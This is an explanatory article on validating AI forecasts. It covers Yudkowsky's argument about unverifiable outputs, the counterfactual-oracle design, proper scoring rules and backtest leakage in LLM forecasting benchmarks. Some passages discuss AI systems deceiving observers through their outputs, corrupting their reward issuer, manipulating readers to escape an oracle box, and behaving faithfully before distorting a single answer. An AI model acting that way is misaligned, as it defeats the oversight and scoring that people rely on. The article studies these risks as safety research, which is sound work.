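# Whether AI-generated predictions can be validated without acting on them

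## The claim, the reply and the terms needed to judge them

An AI-generated prediction is a statement an AI system produces that some observation could show to be right or wrong, such as a forecast of rain in Lisbon tomorrow or of a company's profit next quarter. Most come with a probability. Validating them means finding out how much to believe them, usually by comparing many of them with what happened. Weather forecasters did this long before AI, and the procedure is the same whether a person or a machine makes the forecast.

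The procedure matters to AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because of an argument about systems more capable than their users. If people can't judge such a system's advice by examining it, the only test left seems to be to follow it, and following bad advice from a very capable system could be disastrous. A common reply is that predictions differ from advice because people can wait to see whether a prediction comes true without acting on it in the meantime.

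A prediction is a claim that something is or will be the case. A proposal is a recommendation to do something. An intervention is a deliberate change to the world, as opposed to observing it. "The river will flood on Thursday" is a prediction, "open the sluice gates on Wednesday" is a proposal, and opening the gates is an intervention. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hope to build safe AI on this distinction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a system that predicts the consequences of actions without choosing its outputs to bring about any of those consequences.

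### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known version of the claim comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AGI Ruin* gives a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone if people build it with present methods. Points 28 to 30 contain the argument about checking, which has roughly the following premises and conclusion.

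1. In the domain where it is working, the AI is smarter than its users. It searches options that they do not think of, and they cannot foresee all the consequences of its outputs by their own thinking (point 28).
2. Between an output and its real consequences lies the world, which is huge and which people know only in part (point 29).
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves depends on facts that the AI has worked out and they have not. An AI whose plans people could fully trace in advance would be much weaker than they are in that domain (point 30).
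4. So people cannot inspect an output and determine whether its consequences will be good.

Point 30 concerns AI outputs that could accomplish a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for one very large task that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stand-in example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He uses it to show how hard such a task would be and does not recommend it. He claims that no output exists that could save the world and that people could also check before acting on it. His argument needs to hold only for these outputs, the ones that would matter most, and not for a restaurant tip or a spreadsheet formula.

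In point 36, he adds the example of someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the complete design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses regularities of physics that they have never heard of.

The argument needs two more premises to get from "people cannot judge the output by inspecting it" to "people can judge it only by carrying it out, which may be fatal." The first, which Yudkowsky states in point 3, is that above some level of capability a failure kills everyone, so nobody learns from it and tries again. The second, which he leaves unstated, is that inspection and execution are the only two ways to judge what an AI produces. The reply is that this second premise is false, and someone can make this reply and still accept the rest of the argument.

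### The reply, and the half of it that Yudkowsky supplies

Suppose operators ask an AI not for a plan but for the probabilities of a thousand events whose outcomes don't depend on its answers. A computer stores the answers where no person can read them, then compares each one with what happened. This measures how well the system predicts events of that sort, without requiring the operators to understand its reasoning or rely on its answers.

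Part of the reply is already in point 21 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky contrasts beliefs with goals. If a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", so the system scores worse in training and training corrects the error. Goals get no such correction, because a system can behave well on every test case while pursuing something its designers never wanted, and no fact about the world will contradict it. Yudkowsky draws the pessimistic conclusion that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. The reply requires the same premise, that predictions have an external standard of correctness, which people can apply without understanding how the system arrived at its answer.

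Point 21 doesn't settle whether the scoring is safe or whether the answers express what the system actually expects, and the reply needs both to be true. Yudkowsky doubts both. He thinks a machine much smarter than people could probably escape their control merely by producing outputs that they look at. He also argues that a system that understands its own situation can choose visible outputs in order to deceive (point 31), so good behaviour under observation proves little.

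A design that predates the essay by five years deals with a good part of this. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an "oracle", an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They assume the worst about it: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would talk somebody into releasing it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works in these steps:

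- The operators ask about some quantity that they can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
- The oracle answers. With a small probability, a random event that the authors call an erasure then hides the answer from every human being.
- After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer.

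The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it can gain from being accurate but not from manipulating readers. Because it must answer before it has information about whether the answer will be read, it gives people the same answers it would give if nobody were going to read them.

Even in its strongest form, the reply depends on two conditions. The first, which Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge, is that the automatic scorer must resist tampering. Yudkowsky warns in his point 18 that a system can obtain a high reward by corrupting whatever issues it. The second is that the system must actually pursue its reward, since the incentive argument covers no other kind. Yudkowsky denies that training reliably produces such a system, and Paul Christiano, his best-known critic, agrees with him on this. A system with some other aim might predict share prices faithfully for years and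 then distort a single answer to serve that aim. Its record of hits and misses would still be a genuine measurement, but only of its performance on the questions that were scored.

### How to score a probability

A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain. Scoring such a forecast requires a rule that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The usual choice is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

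If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports that rain is certain scores a perfect 0 on wet days and the worst possible 1 on dry days, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score when the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
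| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

Whatever the true chance is, a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting it. If the true chance is q and the report is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is a penalty for reporting anything other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q.

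A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, where a lower score is better. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. This rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating, and training a model on it would teach the model to exaggerate too.

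Armstrong and O'Rourke need a proper scoring rule for the same reason, since their oracle will give whatever answer scores highest. In their general recipe, F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, and g is any smooth curve that bends upwards throughout. The rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is proper because its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared error with its sign reversed, plus a term F² that depends only on the outcome. The oracle cannot influence that term if nobody reads its answer, but it may be able to once people read the answer and respond to it.

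Calibration is often confused with accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they use. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 70% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains at exactly those rates. He is also calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.17, because he can partly tell the wet days from the dry ones. Calibration alone therefore shows that a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen, but not that the forecaster knows anything beyond how often it rains there.

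Both measures need many forecasts. Out of 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 will happen, so 100 forecasts are too few to tell reliably whether the events a forecaster rates at 70% happen 70% or 65% of the time. An average can also hide the one case that matters. If a model gives a disaster probability 0 and the disaster happens, the model gets the worst possible score of 1 on that question, but this adds only 0.001 to its average over a thousand questions.

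### Four levels of exposure

Checks on predictions differ greatly in what they put at risk. Exposure here means the harm that people or systems could suffer because somebody relied on a prediction or ran a trial. The table illustrates its four levels with a household that has spilled wine on a wool carpet and has a prediction that a certain cleaner will remove the stain without bleaching the wool.

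| Level of exposure | How the check works | The carpet |
|---|---|---|
| No new observation | Compare the prediction with facts already on record, or check it by calculation | Look up what happened to wool carpets that other people cleaned with the product last year |
| Passive observation | Write the prediction down and watch events that would take place anyway | A neighbour is about to use the same cleaner on her own wool carpet; see how it turns out |
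| Contained or substitute experiment | Intervene on something small, isolated or standing in for the real thing | Dab the cleaner on a corner under the sofa |
| Full use | Act on the prediction where the stakes are | Clean the whole carpet |

Exposure counts only the harm that the check or the reliance adds. If a storm forecast is kept secret, the storm sinks the same ships it would have sunk without the forecast, so scoring the forecast afterwards is passive observation, however much damage the storm does. The levels rank checks by how far the checker has to intervene, not by how dangerous they are. A contained experiment on a virus can threaten more people than the full use of a carpet cleaner. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that for the outputs that matter, every check short of full use is uninformative. The reply is that people can often learn a lot about predictions from checks at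 the two lowest levels.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano (2022) raises a second objection to Yudkowsky, which does not depend on the difference between predictions and proposals. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* answers the essay point by point. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), thinks the claim that people could not verify an AI's most important proposals is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A middling computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and a physicist can confirm that general relativity fits the evidence, without being able to come up with either.

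Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before then. This matters for track records because Yudkowsky expects the step to highly intelligent systems to be so drastic that evidence from weaker ones may not carry over. Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a leap, because developers would keep training systems as their abilities gradually rise. If he is right, a scoring record could grow along with the system, and people would not have to rely on a single extrapolation.

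Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly see is working. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists code and mathematics among the tasks where checking takes less work than solving. A calculator can check a sum with no new observation of the world, but the standard way to check code is to compile and run it, which is an experiment and is safe to the extent that the machine is isolated.

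John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. One of his arguments is that many people get their intuition that checking is easier than solving from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Since these problems are selected for being easy to check, they don't show that checking is easy in general. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

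Wentworth's other argument is based on products in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He thinks that if he studied almost any of them in depth, he would find a flaw he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. A desk and screen, for example, can leave the neck at an awkward angle for months before the owner connects the pain with the furniture. Buyers do not know what to look for, so makers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects that an AI doing alignment research for people who do not know what to look for would deliver work with the same kind of flaw.

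Christiano has replies to some of this. A customer who asks for a program that stops can reject any program if it is unclear whether it stops. Finding a security hole in a large body of code is hard, but confirming one is fairly easy once it has been pointed out, and other AI systems could point it out. A check can also be useful without catching everything, because a fair chance of exposure deters a good deal of fraud. Wentworth responds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If survival depends on one property of a system that is hard to verify, it does not help that the other properties are easy to verify.

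Much of the disagreement is thus about how many errors a check may let through, which depends on the stakes. Christiano's case is strong for ordinary research, where people find and fix mistakes later. It is weaker for the irreversible step Yudkowsky has in mind, particularly if the system that produced the work is trying to deceive the checker.

Part of Wentworth's objection doesn't apply to scored predictions. The question is fixed before the answer is given and events settle it, so the checker doesn't need expertise in judging quality. The rest of the objection still applies to the choice of question. For example, a buyer might ask whether a chair will bear his weight and get a perfectly calibrated yes, but not think to ask whether it will hurt his neck.

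### When the prediction is about a plan

The reply so far covers events whose outcomes don't depend on what anyone does with the forecast. "What happens if we carry out this plan?" also calls for a prediction. That prediction can have a probability and, in principle, a Brier score, but there is an outcome to check it against only if somebody carries out the plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize this difficulty in their own design. They note that asking the oracle whether a medical treatment will work elicits useful information only if people really do test the treatment when an erasure occurs. A patient therefore still has to take the drug, even though the forecast stays hidden.

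The visitor at the vent was in the same position, since somebody had to switch the machine on. Switching on an air conditioner is harmless, but carrying out a plan on the scale that Yudkowsky discusses is the act whose safety was in doubt, so the reply does not answer his claim. Anyone who wants to believe the forecast without running the plan must rely on other evidence, such as smaller trials or the system's record on other questions, and must give a reason why that evidence applies to this plan.

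## Backtests: scoring predictions about events already past

A backtest is the quickest way to give a forecaster a track record. A model predicts past events using only information that was available before they happened, and researchers compare its predictions with the outcomes. Investors have long tested trading strategies this way on old prices. Researchers now also backtest large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text and can give a probability for almost any event someone can describe.

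### Running a backtest

Suppose researchers want to know how well a model would have forecast the second half of 2024 from July of that year. They go through four steps:

1. They collect questions that people could have asked in July 2024 and that events have since settled. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, use the example of whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December.
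2. They choose a model whose training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, is no later than July 2024.
3. They let the model search the web, but only for pages from before July 2024.
4. The model gives a probability for each question, and a program computes the Brier scores.

The main advantage of backtests is that researchers don't have to wait for events to happen. Alur and colleagues backtested their forecasting system on 1,610 questions from 322 prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. They also ran it for a week in August 2025 on markets that were still open, but only 64 of those had closed when they scored the results.

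Backtests also have the lowest level of exposure, since nobody relies on the forecasts and the model cannot affect outcomes that are already fixed. But the score measures foresight only if the model has no information about those outcomes. Any such information that reaches the model is leakage, which can happen in several ways.

### Questions that give away their answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a question can reveal its answer by being in the test. It gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and who can already grade the reply. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

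Real questions have the same flaw. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that works out that it is taking the test in 2025 can answer no without knowing anything about her health, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A question set that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 contains only questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them is whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could be in the set only if the answer was yes, because a no could not be settled until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% in a later set, can be answered this way.

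Questions that researchers write after the events, from news reports, are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no news to read. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

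### Searches that return later knowledge

Most forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest the search must return only what was online on the earlier date. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines' date filters don't do this reliably. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to the months before October 2024, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October.

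The order of search results can leak information about later events even if every page really is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may well have existed in 2018, but today's search engine ranks them by what people have since found important, so removing pages that contain later facts does not fix the problem.

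In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They ran date-filtered searches for about 390 settled questions and had a language model grade each of the roughly 73,000 pages for later information. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with a major clue from after the filter date, and searches for 41% returned a page that gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

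Some pages kept their original date after being updated, such as a database of missile launches dated 2017 that included launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with links to recent news in the margin, and some carried a false date. A few revealed the answer by what they left out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows that there was none by 2024.

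El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With only the clean pages, an LLM had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With only the pages that contained major clues or the answer, it scored 0.108. Leakage can therefore make a forecaster with almost no skill look like a good one. The result doesn't show how much a typical backtest exaggerates a forecaster's skill, because the researchers selected questions with a known leak.

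In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches after the events. Three of the services could filter out later pages, but their filtered results still effectively revealed the outcome for between 43% and 92% of the questions. The check for such leaks also flagged 10% of questions in one service's original recordings, which could not contain later information, so some flags are false alarms or reflect answers that were already public. An LLM scored 0.080 (lower is better) with filtered results from the leakiest service and 0.224 with results recorded before the events. Prediction-market prices scored 0.176 on the full question set. A researcher who trusted the date filter would therefore have concluded that the model was much better than the market, when it was worse.

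Leakage can also come from the model's own training. Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o normally gave October 2023 as its cutoff and answered that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the American and Chinese presidents had met on 15 November. They don't count this as proof of leakage, because newspapers had already discussed such a meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date. They suggest testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

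### Copying and gambling

Even without leakage, a model can match human forecasters in a backtest by copying their forecasts, without any forecasting ability of its own. Many questions come from websites where people have posted forecasts and reasons for them, sometimes for years, and a model may find these in its training text or through search. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much a model improves on the human forecast.

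They also show how a leaderboard can reward gambling. In their example, a hidden fair coin decides whether every other coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. The honest forecast for each toss is 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says two-thirds every time averages about 0.22 if the coins are biased towards heads and 0.33 if they aren't. His expected score of 0.28 is worse than the honest forecaster's, but he beats the honest forecaster half the time. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes honesty best for the expected score, not for the chance of coming first.

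The answers to hundreds of questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a model that was overconfident about the winner could score well on many of them if it guessed right. If researchers test many models on such questions and keep the best, they may well keep one that was overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues do not know whether current models make overconfident guesses of this kind. They propose repeating the test over several periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event affects all the results.

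### Claims of parity with superforecasters

These problems matter most for claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater make the most careful of these claims. In their system, ten copies of an LLM research each question separately, a supervising model looks into their disagreements, and a formula then pushes the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the system scored 0.1076. The median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110. The difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers claim parity.

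The superforecasters, however, gave their answers before the events, while the AI system gave most of its answers afterwards. Alur and colleagues therefore used another LLM to look for leaks, and they estimate that 1.65% of search results contained later information. Without the supervisor and the final formula, the system scored 0.1159. Removing every forecast that the checker flagged changed this only to 0.1161. Assuming a forecast of 50% for every question with five or more flags brought it to 0.1166.

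This is good evidence that obvious leaks in the search results do not explain the score, but weaker evidence against leaks that the checker tends to miss. People reviewed 502 of the checker's decisions and found 25 real leaks, nine of which it had missed. Both recalculated scores depend on the same checker, so neither corrects for the leaks it misses.

The system's other results are weaker. On the harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, it did worse than the market prices, scoring 0.1258 against their 0.1106. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, it scored 0.075 when it could see the market price, close to the superforecasters' 0.074, but 0.085 when it could not. In the live test it did slightly better than the market, with 0.1002 against 0.1111, but according to the paper, 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart. No superforecasters took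 part in that test.

Earlier claims that LLMs forecast as well as or better than people also came largely from backtests. El Lahib and colleagues note that most of those backtests relied on date filters or on the dates printed on pages. Paleka and colleagues admit they can't prove that the flaws they found inflated any of these results, but they argue that nobody can rule it out from the published scores.

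### Why the scores cannot reveal leakage

Bradly Stadie, who co-wrote *AIA Forecaster*, has since studied this question in general terms. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) divides what goes into a backtest score into three parts. Skill is the ability the test is supposed to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on events close to its training cutoff, because its background knowledge is still up to date. Leakage is information about the outcomes themselves.

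Researchers usually check for leakage from training data by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does better on the earlier events, they suspect that it has memorised the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have seen the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and treated the dividing date as the cutoff. They then measured how much better each model's Brier score was than that of a forecast a human crowd had made in advance. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the check wrongly indicated leakage. When the researchers compared all five over the same few months of 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically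 significant. The longer test periods had produced the apparent leakage by giving the models' knowledge more time to become outdated.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtesting can solve this by itself. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, m₀ the score it would have had without leakage, and L the improvement due to leakage. Then

m = m₀ − L.

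Researchers observe the backtest score, m, but neither the score the model would have had without leakage, m₀, nor the improvement from leakage, L. If m is 0.10, the model might have scored 0.10 without leakage, or it might have scored 0.25 and gained 0.15 from leakage. If the only assumptions are that leakage does not make scores worse overall and stops at the cutoff, L can be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which here is 0.90. More questions make the estimate of m more precise but do not narrow this range.

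The upper end of the range is unrealistic, since only a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong would reach it. One could reasonably assume that the honest model would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which would limit L to 0.15. That limit is still more than forty times the difference between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters.

The theorem also implies that equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove a test is free of leakage, because leakage may be hiding a difference in how well the model would have done without it.

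### How much a partial leak is worth

To work out where leakage does most damage, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome. If h is the honest forecast, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the fraction of the distance covered, the model's forecast is

p = (1 − w)h + wY.

If leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the actual outcome, it multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w and its Brier score by (1 − w)². A forecast that would have scored b without leakage therefore scores lower, and so better, by b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

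For example, suppose a model without access to the outcome would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened. Its score would have been (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the gain from full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

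A leak that moves the forecast only halfway to the right answer gives 75% of the benefit of knowing it. Nobody reading the model's answers would suspect memorisation from a forecast of 0.7.

The gain also depends on b, the honest error. If the model's honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 0.9, its score would have been 0.01, and even complete knowledge of the outcome could improve it by only 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that would have surprised an honest forecaster. A good record is also most impressive on these events, so a model that seems to have predicted many surprises deserves particular suspicion.

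### Two repairs and a test with planted answers

Separating skill from leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

One way to detect leakage is to use a known training cutoff. A model's forecasting ability should decline gradually as events get further past the cutoff, while memorised answers should stop abruptly there. If the average error jumps at that date, the size of the jump measures leakage among events just before it. The method gives little information about leakage among events from years earlier. It can also miss leakage if the cutoff is blurred, for example because press reports had largely settled a question before its official date.

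The other is a clean control model, whose training ended before any of the events in the test. Suppose the model under test scores 0.06 better on earlier events than on later ones, and the control scores 0.05 better. The control's advantage can come only from the earlier events being closer to the end of its training, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.01, which researchers can add back to the tested model's Brier score. The control need not forecast equally well, but its knowledge must go stale at the same rate. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage for one model when they used a better-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

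To check these methods, the researchers created leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of one language model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports for one copy included the real outcomes. The researchers removed the outcomes from the other copy's reports but left the rest much the same, so that both copies gained the same background knowledge. They varied the number of reports per question at random between 0 and 64.

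The copy that had read the outcomes gained nothing on questions with no reports. Its advantage was about 0.01 with one report per question and grew steadily to 0.063 with 64 reports. The advantage was thirteen times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

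The cutoff-based method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date in the copy with the answers, compared with 0.012 in the other copy. But the true average gain per question was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the copy had learned to favour "no" in general, which made its later forecasts worse and the jump bigger. A jump can therefore indicate leakage without accurately measuring how much the leakage inflated the score.

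Results for commercial models were mixed. Five models that did better on earlier events showed no significant leakage after the researchers subtracted the matched control's change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff in a comparison with forecasts that related models had made before the events. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the jump was smaller and not significant in a comparison with models from other companies.

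Leakage may be present even when the result is not significant, because the tests on the five models could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more. The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0034, so these methods are far too coarse to confirm or refute a claim that it matches them.

### Freezing the evidence

Another approach is to save the evidence before the events happen. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year. BTF-2 includes about 10,000 stored web pages for each question. A model searches these pages instead of the live web, so the pages can't change after the event, and researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions.

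The BTF-2 paper reports that the benchmark can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004 because it has so many questions and the evidence is fixed. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.143, GPT-5.4 with 0.151 and Grok 4.20 with 0.165.

With frozen evidence, researchers can also find out why a forecast went wrong without relying on hindsight. Claude gave a 30% chance that the lower house of Brazil's parliament would pass a long-delayed recycling bill by the end of 2025. The house passed it in October. Claude's 17 searches were all about the bill and parliamentary procedure. None were about the UN climate summit that Brazil was to host in November, which gave the government a reason to hurry. A stronger system built by Liptay and colleagues noticed the summit and gave the bill a 70% chance.

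Freezing the pages doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In testing, Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. BTF-2 is therefore suitable only for models with earlier cutoffs, and its makers say they will have to keep producing new versions. BTF-2 also covers a single period of less than three months, so a forecaster that takes risks could still score well by getting lucky on a few big events.

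The ranking of pages is a smaller worry. Tao and colleagues point out that the original version of the test stored old pages but used present-day Google to rank them, and BTF-2 uses the search system from that version. In ForecastGym, they avoid this by storing the search results as each service returned them before the event. All the models they tested on these stored results did worse than the market. Switching from one search service to another changed a model's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed from each other by at most 0.027. A backtest score therefore applies to a model and its search tool together, and may not carry over if either changes.

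### Good scores and bad scores

Bad results in a backtest are easier to trust than good ones. Leakage usually helps, so a model that does poorly despite possible leakage would probably have done no better without it. The AIA Forecaster's failure to match the market on 1,610 questions is therefore stronger evidence than its apparent parity with superforecasters. A bad result is harder to trust when the test handicaps the model, for instance by filtering out all undated pages, including useful ones that were available at the time.

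Comparisons between models are also fairly reliable if all of them read the same frozen evidence and finished training before the questions opened. They can show that a new version is better than the old one, or that a system often overlooks politicians' motives. An absolute claim, such as that a model forecasts as well as the best people, needs more support, including at least a set of questions free of leakage or an estimate of leakage precise enough to resolve the difference in dispute.

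Keeping a model ignorant of past outcomes will get harder as models improve. Paleka and colleagues note that training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that new models appear more often, which leaves fewer settled questions whose answers a current model can't have seen. If developers start updating models continuously, there may be none. A more capable model should also be better at working out an outcome from indirect clues, such as an odd ranking of search results or someone's choice to ask the question. The systems that Yudkowsky worries about would be the hardest to keep ignorant of the past. When people can wait for an event's outcome, Zhang and Stadie recommend recording the forecast first, since no model can have memorised an event that hasn't happened.

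## Live forecasts: predicting first and scoring when the outcome arrives

In a live forecast, someone records a prediction before the outcome is known and scores it afterwards. In a typical test, the organisers write questions and set a deadline, each entrant submits probabilities, and a computer stores them until events settle the questions. Live forecasting is passive observation, the second-lowest level of exposure.

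### What waiting buys and what it costs

Live forecasts rule out almost all leakage, because the outcomes don't exist yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says this is why training data can't contaminate ForecastBench, the public test that also supplied questions for the AIA Forecaster. But an event can be partly over by the deadline, as when a question about April's average petrol price is still open in late April. Organisers also decide afterwards which questions count, which is harmless only if the scores don't influence the decision. Metaculus, a forecasting website, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

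The main drawback is the wait for outcomes. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only 50 days after its first submission, even for questions that settle quickly. Superforecasters answered 90 questions from prediction markets and similar sites for ForecastBench in July 2024, and two years later only 57 had been settled. Developers replace their models much faster than that, so live tests rely mostly on questions that settle within weeks or months, and the results often describe systems that already have newer versions.

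### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). They gave 1,000 questions to dozens of LLMs, and a random 200 of those questions to members of the public and to superforecasters. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast from the public. By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, still worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. If the models' progress had continued on a linear trend, they would have matched the superforecasters in November 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own tests and other research.

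Four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute runs ForecastBench, which has two types of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more of them are about one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

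The statistical test behind the claim estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The figure was 41% for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference real only when the figure is below 5%, so the test found no difference. This doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the test found no difference, and adds that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

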